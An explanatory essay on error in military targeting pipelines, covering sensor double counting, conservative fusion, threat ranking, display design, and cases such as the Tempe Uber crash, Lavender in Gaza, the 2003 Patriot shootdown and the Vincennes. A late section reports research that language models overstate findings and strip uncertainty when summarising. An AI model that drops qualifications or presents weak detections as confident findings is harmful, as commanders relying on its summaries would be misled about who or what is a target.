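Double counting makes this correction much weaker. If the tracker has counted the camera's mistake twice and raised the probability to 97.6 percent, the same radar result lowers it only to about 90 percent. If the tracker has counted the mistake three times, the probability stays above 99.8 percent even after the radar result. The software weighs the radar result correctly, but the overcounted camera evidence outweighs it.

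The radar helps only as long as its errors are independent of the camera's. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies faults that undermine this independence. Software can freeze or delay data before fusion. A calibration fault can shift the position a sensor reports while the sensor still seems to work normally, and the fusion software may then attach one vehicle's radar return to the camera's track of another. A decoy may also fool both sensors if it has a metal surface as well as the right shape.

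### One report by several routes

In a network, a single observation can arrive by two routes and be mistaken for two observations. Suppose the drone's software reports the crane as a launcher to headquarters and to a neighbouring unit. The neighbouring unit adds the launcher to its map and later sends it to headquarters. Headquarters now has two reports of a launcher at the same place, from different senders and at different times. If its software multiplies the odds by 90 for each report, it calculates a 97.6 percent probability that the object is a launcher, even though both reports come from the same observation of a crane.

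Headquarters may then send its combined estimate to everyone, including the drone crew. The crew gets its own wrong label back with a higher probability and what looks like a second source. If the crew's software adds this estimate to the track and sends the track out again, the probability can keep rising even though nobody has looked at the vehicle since.

According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), one common reason why data streams are correlated is that one stream may already contain measurements from another. It recommends that, where possible, systems exchange only what each new measurement adds to the existing estimate, not the whole estimate. Systems can also attach the identity of the original observation to every report, so that the receiving software can recognise a copy. This works only if the identity is kept at every step. An analyst who summarises a track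 in a written report may leave the identity out, and software that later reads the report then cannot tell that the report and the track came from the same drone.

### Conservative fusion and its price

If nobody knows how much two reports overlap, the software can allow for the worst case when it combines them. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) calls a method conservative if it guarantees that the combined estimate does not understate its error.

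The best-known method is covariance intersection. For a single quantity, such as a vehicle's distance along a road, it combines two estimates with variances A and B (the variance is the average squared error) as follows:

1 / combined variance = w / A + (1 − w) / B

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses it to minimise the combined variance. Because the two weights, w and 1 − w, add up to 1, the method cannot count the same information twice. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gives an example in which two estimates each have a variance of 1. Fusion that assumes independence gives a combined variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1. For two position reports with a typical error of 10 metres each, the combined error would be given as about 7 metres under the first method and 10 metres under the second.

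If the reports were independent, the 7 metres was correct and the system has thrown away useful information. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method's estimates pessimistic for this reason. The same idea works for labels if the software gives two reports weights that add up to 1. A second launcher label then leaves the probability at 31 percent. This is correct if both labels come from the same camera, but two independent labels should raise it to 97.6 percent. A commander using such a system would be slower to believe that a real launcher was there.

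Evidence discounting is a compromise in which the software gives a report less weight if it seems less reliable or less independent. For example, it could raise the second label's likelihood ratio to the power of 0.1, so the label would multiply the odds by about 1.6 instead of 90. The probability would then rise from 31 to 41 percent. However, someone has to choose the power, and a poor choice brings back one of the two errors.

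*Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017), describes a related fusion method that divides belief among "target", "nontarget" and "target or nontarget". The third category holds belief that a detector's output cannot assign to either of the other two alone, and the amount depends on the detection score and the detector's earlier performance. A weak detector can then contribute a little without pushing the result strongly either way. The method accounts for unreliable detectors, but two copies of the same confident mistake could still reinforce each other.

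Shao and colleagues measured how much is lost through caution in an experiment with language models, which now also combine reports of this kind. In each of 2,976 artificial cases, two sources made three reports each, and each report was right 65 percent of the time. They could calculate the correct probability exactly. Three agreeing reports from one source gave as much evidence as three independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation was 0.3, 1.3 if it was 0.6, and one if they were copies.

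The researchers then told the models to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and it made their answers worse, with a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with independent reports, but it improved when the reports were copies. A blanket rule against double counting can therefore do harm. The experiment was also easier than real intelligence work because the prompts disclosed how the reports depended on one another, which often nobody knows in a war.

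### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Tracking can also go wrong when software discards evidence it should have kept. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had recorded.

The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

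| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
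| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Each time it relabeled the woman, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

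The sensors had followed her across the road for more than four seconds. A tracker that kept her positions and ignored the label would have had good evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane. The radar had estimated her speed, but at the first handover between sensors, 0.4 seconds later, the software treated the lidar's detection as a new object and could not determine its speed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software gave some tracking methods priority over others and favoured recent observations.

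The lost tracking history was one of several causes of the crash. The design did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and expected the operator to intervene. The car gave no alert when that second began and sounded one only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It attributed her distraction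 to automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails, and criticised Uber for removing a second operator and rarely checking the videos of its staff.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The Tempe car was a prototype, and military trackers may never have had this flaw. But discarding earlier positions would be dangerous in a targeting pipeline. Suppose a drone follows a lorry for two hours as it stops at a farm, a market and a school, and the detector then relabels it as a launcher. Those stops are some of the best evidence that the lorry is civilian. If the software starts a new track when the label changes, a reviewer ten minutes later may see a launcher with only ten minutes of history and no record of the stops.

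### Database records as a starting point

For a fixed site, the starting odds in Bayes' rule often come from an existing record. Suppose a database lists a compound as a missile depot, and such records are right 90 percent of the time, so the odds that it is a depot start at 9 to 1. If a new image shows a playground, and a playground is 50 times as likely at a civilian site as at a depot, the odds fall to 9 to 50, and the probability of a depot falls to about 15 percent. Strong new evidence can overturn the record, but only if someone looks for it.

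Analysts often use the new image for something other than identifying the building, such as confirming that it is still standing or measuring its exact position. The results would be equally likely whether the building was a school or a depot, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 90 percent. However, the file now contains a recent image next to an old identification, and a reader may think the image supports the identification too.

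Records also go out of date. If a record was 95 percent reliable when an analyst wrote it, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that the site permanently changes use, the record is only about 57 percent reliable after ten years. A Kalman filter accounts for aging information about moving objects by increasing the uncertainty of a position until a new observation arrives. A database entry stays the same unless someone updates it, so a stale record like the one for Minab, in Iran, can look as reliable as a new one.

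Reports based on the same record can also look like independent agreement. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* warns that data streams are correlated if they reuse the same map or starting assumptions. Suppose two units consult the database and each report a 90 percent probability that the compound is a depot. Software that treats the reports as independent evidence multiplies their odds of 9 to 1 to get 81 to 1, or 98.8 percent, although neither unit has examined the site. People who review each other's work can also share an assumption.

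Target vetting could reveal an error in the record, but commanders request it mainly for targets that already seem doubtful. A site with an old record, a new image and agreement between two units may not seem doubtful.

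## How threat ranking changes the weight of an error

Detection and fusion can leave a targeting cell with far more tracks than it has time to examine. Threat ranking orders them so that people look first at the objects that appear most dangerous or important. The ranking typically depends on an object's class, location and behavior. A mistake about any of these can move the object up or down the list, but a mistake about its class usually moves it furthest.

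### From a label to a place on the list

Some ranking software follows fixed rules. An air-defence system might treat an object as a hostile missile if it is fast, descending towards the battery and does not answer a request to identify itself. Other software adds up points. Suppose the software in the hypothetical region gives each vehicle up to 60 points for its class, 20 for its position and 20 for its behaviour. Suppose also that a commander sees only vehicles with 70 points or more. The mobile crane whose boom resembles a missile tube stands near a friendly base.

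| | Crane labelled "truck" | Crane labelled "launcher" |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 5 | 60 |
| Position | 15 | 15 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 80 |

The label alone moves the crane's score from well below the cut-off to well above it. No vehicle labelled as a truck can reach the cut-off, because full marks for position and behaviour would bring its score only to 45. The label therefore determines whether a vehicle can make the list at all, even though nobody wrote a rule saying so. A real launcher mislabelled as a truck stays off the list even if it parks under trees within range of the base, which a person might find suspicious.

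Designers can soften the gate by using the probability of each class instead of the label. If the crane has a 31 percent chance of being a launcher, it gets 31 percent of the launcher points and 69 percent of the truck points, for a total of 42. That keeps it off the list, but it also keeps off a real launcher that has been labeled only once. If the tracker has counted the same mistake twice and raised the probability to 97.6 percent, the crane scores 79 and appears on the list.

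### False alarms reach a person, but misses rarely do

Suppose now that the software simply sends all 145 vehicles labelled as launchers to a reviewer. Nobody reviews the other 9,855 vehicles, which include the five launchers the software missed. A perfect reviewer would remove all 100 false alarms, but the list would still contain only 45 of the 50 launchers. A less than perfect reviewer would also reject some real launchers, so reviewing the list can lower the share of launchers found but cannot raise it.

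The reason for this arrangement is workload. At 72 seconds per vehicle, the pace that the Army's goal implies, one person could review the 145 labels in about three hours. The remaining 9,855 vehicles would take 197 hours. Checking a random 500 of them would take ten hours and have only a 23 percent chance of finding at least one missed launcher.

The reviewer would find far more missed launchers by checking vehicles that scored just below the cut-off than by checking a random sample. In the earlier example, lowering the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 added 504 vehicles, four of which were launchers. A random sample of the same size would contain 0.26 launchers on average. The scores can therefore help recover misses, but only if the software keeps the lower-scoring boxes and someone has ten hours to review them. Otherwise, finding the missed launchers depends on evidence from outside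 the list, such as an intercepted signal or, at worst, a launch.

This one-sided review also affects retraining. If developers retrain the detector on the reviewer's corrections, they get up to 100 examples of ordinary vehicles it mistook for launchers and none of launchers it missed. The false-alarm rate may then improve while the detector keeps missing launchers, and the unit's records would show only the improvement.

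The errors a reviewer can catch are false alarms, which could lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle. Review therefore helps protect civilians, but it offers almost no protection to troops within range of a missed launcher.

### Why the top of the list looks better than it is

Ranking also tends to put an overestimated option first, even if the scores are right on average, because a positive error makes an option more likely to come first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Suppose someone chooses among three options that are all worth zero, using estimates whose random errors average zero and have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by that amount.

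The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. In a correction to the paper's figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) give the expected disappointment as 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The effect grows with the number of options. With 30 equal options, the highest estimate is about two standard deviations too high on average, and with 10,000 it is nearly four. A search over a wider area therefore produces a higher top threat score even if the area contains nothing more dangerous.

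Suppose a fully informed analyst would give 100 vehicles threat scores averaging 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The software's scores differ from the analyst's by a random error with the same standard deviation. Across all 100 vehicles the errors cancel out, but the ten vehicles the software ranks highest will average about 75 on its scores and about 62 on the analyst's.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what is already known about the options as a group. In the simplest case this pulls every score towards the average:

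corrected score = average + [V / (V + E)] × (score − average)

Here V is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance of the errors. In the example both are 100, so a score of 75 becomes 62.5.

If every score is equally uncertain, the correction leaves the order unchanged. It can change the order when some objects are harder to see than others. Suppose two vehicles both score 80, one from a clear image with a typical error of 5 points and one from a hazy image with a typical error of 20. The correction lowers the first score to 74 and the second to 56. Without it, poorly seen vehicles will be overrepresented at the top of the list, because large errors produce more extreme scores.

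The correction is limited in war because someone has to estimate V and E, and both may change when the pipeline moves to a new region. It also addresses random errors, but the crane scores highly because it looks like a launcher, which is a systematic error. The optimizer's curse makes the top of a list less good than its scores suggest, but the top is usually still the best place for reviewers to look.

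### The cut-off is a commander's choice

Someone decides how far down the list to go, no matter how the software calculates its scores. Comparing the three detector thresholds from the earlier example step by step shows what each extension of the list adds.

| Confidence score | Launchers added | Other vehicles added | Launchers among those added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 35 | 20 | 64% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 10 | 80 | 11% |
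| 0.2 to 0.5 | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |

The list down to 0.5 has a precision of 31 percent, but only one in nine of the vehicles added by the last extension is a launcher. A commander who hears the overall figure might assume that it applies to every vehicle on the list. Whether ten more launchers are worth 80 more false alarms depends on what the launchers could do, what the other 80 vehicles are and how good the review is. The software cannot determine this, so choosing the cut-off is a command decision even if it looks like a technical one.

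Commanders can also set the cut-off indirectly, by asking for a set number of targets. If a commander wants 55 a day, the first day's targets all score above 0.9, and 35 of them are launchers. If no new launchers arrive, the second day's 55 come from the next band down, and about six of them are launchers. The share of launchers falls because the quota has lowered the cut-off, not because the detector has got worse.

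### Lavender in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have described a system that ranked people instead of vehicles, with a cut-off that moved in this way. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on accounts from six officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said a program called Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives, then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people who shared them. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

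That total depended on the threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at the staff for more. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. The pressure for more targets may have come from the top. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

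The reported error rate of 10 percent comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers act on the program's results without examining the intelligence behind them. Since the sample came from people already on the list, the 90 percent figure measures precision. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 wrong identifications.

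The true number could well be higher. A sample taken at one threshold does not describe the list after the threshold is lowered. The figure also depends on who counted as an operative. One source said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

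B. said human review took about 20 seconds per person and consisted of checking that the target was a man, for example by listening to a voice. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." At that pace, one officer could clear 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but not a man who had inherited a militant's phone or shared his name, both of which the officers named as sources of error.

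The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, saying it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

Both sides could be right about how targets are checked, because an army can require independent checks that some of its officers, under pressure, reduce to 20 seconds in practice. But their accounts of what Lavender does contradict each other, and other reporting supports the officers' version. The NZ Herald also describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that scores, as a percentage, how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF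 does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Israeli military's term for expected civilian casualties. CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) reports that the army rejected the film's testimony from 24 soldiers and intelligence officers. The film adds witnesses, but it is not fully independent confirmation of the 2024 report because Abraham worked on both.

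The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported in response that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions, and that in some cases the air force had diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared near the target. This is evidence that people exercised judgement about harm to bystanders, but it reveals little about how carefully anyone had checked that the target was a militant, which the officers said was the weakest part of the review.

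RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The 10 percent and 20-second figures are therefore best treated as testimony, not measurements. Ben Daniel argues that when officers spend only seconds approving each of thousands of targets, a human signature on each strike is very little evidence of who is being killed. If B.'s description is accurate, Daniel is also right arithmetically, because a check that cannot detect the usual errors barely changes the error rate.

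### The Patriot shootdown of 2003

The facts are much better established for an accident in the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado strike aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which had access to American witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

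On the night of 22 March, the Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It carried an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly. Ground crew had tested the system before the engines started, and the navigator later checked its switches. But unknown to the crew, the system had developed a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show.

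As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The descending Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew queried the track and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired. The missile hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

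The classification brought the track under self-defence rules that allowed the battery to fire on its own authority, and the crew complied with those rules. The inquiry found that the classification criteria were far too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria make the system less likely to miss a real missile but more likely to classify a friendly aircraft as one, and the crew had a minute to notice that error.

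Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and practised recognising generic threats, not false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile.

The crew also had little independent evidence. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had not received the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria already included the missing IFF reply, so anyone who took the failed query as a second sign of a missile was counting the effect of one broken device twice.

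Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that writers often cite the case as an example of automation bias. The operators could have overridden the machine, and Coco attributes their failure to do so partly to a lack of proper training. The inquiry put it slightly differently, describing the crew as fully trained but in the wrong things. It listed eight contributory factors, including the aircraft's route and the misleading instructions for flying without IFF. The crew trusted the classification more than it deserved, but the Army had taught them to, and they had no access to most of the evidence that might have changed their minds.

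Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, likewise treat the problem as organisational. They describe the Army's approach to Patriot as biased towards the system, and the Navy's approach to its Aegis combat system as favouring the human operator. The Navy's approach has not prevented disasters either. Its cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the system could fail. Both changes would give aircrew a chance to find the fault long before a missile battery had only a minute to identify their aircraft.

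## What the command display shows and leaves out

By the time a vehicle appears on a commander's screen, the software has usually stored details such as its scores for other classes, the time of each image and the sensor that took it. A map showing all of this for several hundred vehicles would be unreadable, so designers reduce each estimate to a symbol, a coloured box or a line in a list. Reviewers who don't know that the display omits this evidence are unlikely to ask for it.

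### From an estimate to a symbol

Suppose a drone photographed the mobile crane at 09:10, and a commander looks at the map at 11:40.

| What the software has stored | What the map shows | What a reviewer may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 0.84 for launcher, 0.11 for truck and 0.04 for bus | A launcher symbol | No other class was plausible |
| A 31 percent probability that it is a launcher | The same symbol as for a near-certain launcher | The vehicle is almost certainly a launcher |
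| An image from 09:10 | A map with the time 11:40 | The vehicle is there now |
| One image, which two units have reported | "2 sources" | Two sensors agree |
| Other boxes that scored below the threshold | Empty ground | The software found nothing there |

The age of the image may be the easiest of these to overlook, because the map itself is current. A vehicle that left at 09:10 and drove at 40 kilometres an hour would be 100 kilometres away by 11:40.

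Leaving out the confidence score also wastes the reviewer's time. Of the 145 vehicles labelled as launchers in the hypothetical region, the 55 that score above 0.9 include 35 launchers, and the other 90 include only ten. A reviewer with one hour can check 50 vehicles at 72 seconds each. If all 145 have the same symbol, the reviewer has to pick at random and will find about 16 launchers. If the two groups have different symbols, the reviewer can start with the higher-scoring group and find about 32. A reviewer looking for false alarms would start with the lower-scoring group instead and find about 44, compared with about 34 when picking at random.

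### Boxes draw attention away from other objects

A box around an object also affects where people look, which is mostly a benefit. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022), 25 people searched a room for one of 32 toy-block objects while wearing a headset that could overlay cues on their view. Without a cue, they took 10.2 seconds on average and chose the wrong object 18.8 percent of the time. With an arrow pointing to the target, they took 4.9 seconds and were wrong 7.3 percent of the time. But the arrow was always correct, and the researchers suspected that some people followed it without checking that the object matched the one they had seen at the start.

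Cueing causes problems when something important has no cue. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested this in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory with eight military and eight civilian participants. Each participant wore glasses that simulated a helmet display and searched hilly terrain, projected on the walls of a room, for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. For every tank and half of the mines, the display showed an arrow towards the target, which became a marker once the target was in view, but it never cued the soldiers.

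In a tenth of the trials, a nuclear device also appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. It never had a cue, but it stood out more from the background than the other targets, and the researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else. Participants found it 72 percent of the time when it was near a soldier and 53 percent when it was near a tank with a cue.

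The experiment can't show that the cue caused the whole difference. Tanks and soldiers look different, and participants reported only one object per trial, so a cue that led them quickly to the tank also gave them less time to come across the device. People tend to miss rare targets anyway, as the 28 percent that participants missed beside a soldier suggests. But an analyst's work has the same features. The software marks a truck, the analyst deals with it and moves on to the next image, and an unmarked launcher 200 metres away goes unnoticed.

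Yeh and colleagues' result suggests that someone should search part of the imagery without any boxes, especially for the few objects that matter most. Removing the boxes altogether would be a poor remedy, since they make searching much faster.

### Showing how sure the software is

An obvious remedy for a display that leaves out the software's confidence is to add it. The best-known experiment on this comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw a continually updated display of the aid's current confidence and its recent trend.

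The pilots who saw updated confidence scores had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. A confidence score that varies from case to case can help a pilot decide whether to follow the aid now, which an overall accuracy figure such as 80 percent does not.

However, if a pilot treats the wrong kind of icing, the aircraft soon handles badly, and the pilot can try something else. A reviewer who approves the crane as a target gets no comparable warning before the strike.

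Canadian researchers studied a simpler aid for soldiers. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises simulated tests of such an aid by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands. Participants found it hard to estimate how reliable the aid was, and their trust in it did not match its accuracy. When the researchers told them how reliable the aid was, they relied on it more appropriately.

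The researchers judged what was appropriate by calculating how readily an ideal observer would shoot, given how common enemies were and how bad each kind of mistake would be. If there are 50 friends and 50 enemies ahead and one in five of the friends' transponders fails, ten friends and all 50 enemies will give no reply, so the odds that a silent person is an enemy are 5 to 1. If half of the transponders fail, 25 friends will be silent and the odds drop to 2 to 1, so a soldier should want more evidence from other cues before shooting. A soldier who shoots just as readily in both cases is misjudging the aid in at least one of them.

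A later experiment in the same project compared ways of showing the aid's reliability. A symbol that faded as reliability fell helped participants tell friends from enemies. Participants also relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when the display showed them separately. Changing the target symbol itself may therefore help more than showing a percentage in a side panel.

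These results are consistent with McGuirl and Sarter's. The Canadian participants did better when they knew the overall reliability than when they had to guess it. All of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots knew it, and seeing the system's current confidence helped them further. However, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes the wider findings as mixed, and cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a confidence percentage had little effect on reliance when people also saw the model's stated accuracy.

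The wording of the advice matters too. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* reports another icing experiment, with 27 pilots. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the aircraft's condition, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. Both displays helped when their information was correct. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, and the drop was particularly large with the command display. A targeting screen that shows "possible launcher" is closer to the status display, and one that opens with a choice of weapons is closer to the command display.

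All of this assumes that the confidence score is informative. Displaying the 90 percent confidence of the Air Force's experimental target recogniser would have made its errors more convincing. Even a display that preserves the software's uncertainty can't correct a model whose scores are no longer reliable for the region.

### Whether explanations help

Some designers also show why the software chose a label, often with a heat map that highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the result. For the crane, the map would probably highlight the boom. A reviewer would have good reason to reject the label if the map highlighted empty ground, but a highlight over something long and tubular looks like a good reason to accept it.

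The same difficulty appears in experiments outside the military. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

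Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with an AI that suggested an exit. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check, for example by highlighting a route, participants accepted fewer wrong answers. If the highlighted route ran through a wall, they could see the mistake without solving the maze themselves.

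Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on whether it makes the answer easier to check. A heat map over the crane's boom shows what influenced the label, but the reviewer still has to work out whether the object is a launcher. A second photograph from the side, the time of the image or the vehicle's earlier stops would give the reviewer something to test the label against. This evidence is simpler than a heat map and probably more useful, although a blurred vehicle is far harder to check than a maze.

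### When a language model writes the summary

The language models in Maven can reduce thousands of detections to a few paragraphs. A reviewer can usually select a symbol on a map and look at the image of the object it stands for, but a sentence in a summary may depend on hundreds of objects, so there is no single image to open.

Suppose a model receives the 145 launcher labels and writes that there are "145 launchers in the region, with a concentration near the port". Both claims could mislead a commander. Only 31 percent of the labels are correct, so the best estimate is 45 launchers. The labels are concentrated near the port, but they may mark cranes there rather than enemy launchers, because false alarms cluster wherever many objects resemble the target.

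A claim that combines several detections can also be much less likely to be true than any one of them. If four neighbouring vehicles each have a 31 percent chance of being a launcher, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are launchers is 0.31⁴, or about 1 percent. Yet "a battery of four launchers" sounds like a stronger finding than "a possible launcher". The true probability could be higher if launchers usually travel together, but the summary would have to show whether it relied on that assumption.

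People also interpret words for probability differently. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets a standard scale for US intelligence agencies, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent. On that scale, the crane is "unlikely" to be a launcher, even though the detector labels it "launcher". A language model that sees only the label, or mistakes the score of 0.84 for a probability, could easily write "very likely".

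Research on science writing suggests that language models tend to drop such qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three of them, including ChatGPT-4o, did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

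People reading a command display may not notice what it leaves out. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models' answers were correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match each model's internal confidence, people could better judge which answers were correct.

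These experiments tested models that are now well out of date on scientific papers and exam-style questions. Newer models may do much better, particularly with clear instructions. In the double-counting experiment by Shao and colleagues, the larger models followed such instructions almost perfectly, but the prompts specified how the reports depended on one another. If detections reach a language model without their scores, times and sources, even an excellent model must omit the uncertainty or guess at it. There seems to be no public test of how well Maven's summaries preserve this uncertainty.

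A summary could also show more of the uncertainty than a map does. Ordinary software could calculate the expected number of launchers, the age of the oldest image and the number of separate sensors. The language model could then put these figures into sentences with links to the images. "About 45 of these 145 vehicles are probably launchers, and 60 labels rest on a single image" would be more useful to a commander than 145 identical symbols.

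### The USS Vincennes

A display can also mislead people when the data behind it is right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the system's data tapes. The U.S. Department of Defense's report on the inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the tapes with what the crew believed.

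| | What the data showed | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A civilian code throughout | A military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent in the last miles |
| Type of aircraft | Nothing definite | An F-14 |

The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and a jammed gun forced the ship to turn so sharply that books and loose equipment fell to the control room floor. The flight lasted seven minutes, and Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the possible threat.

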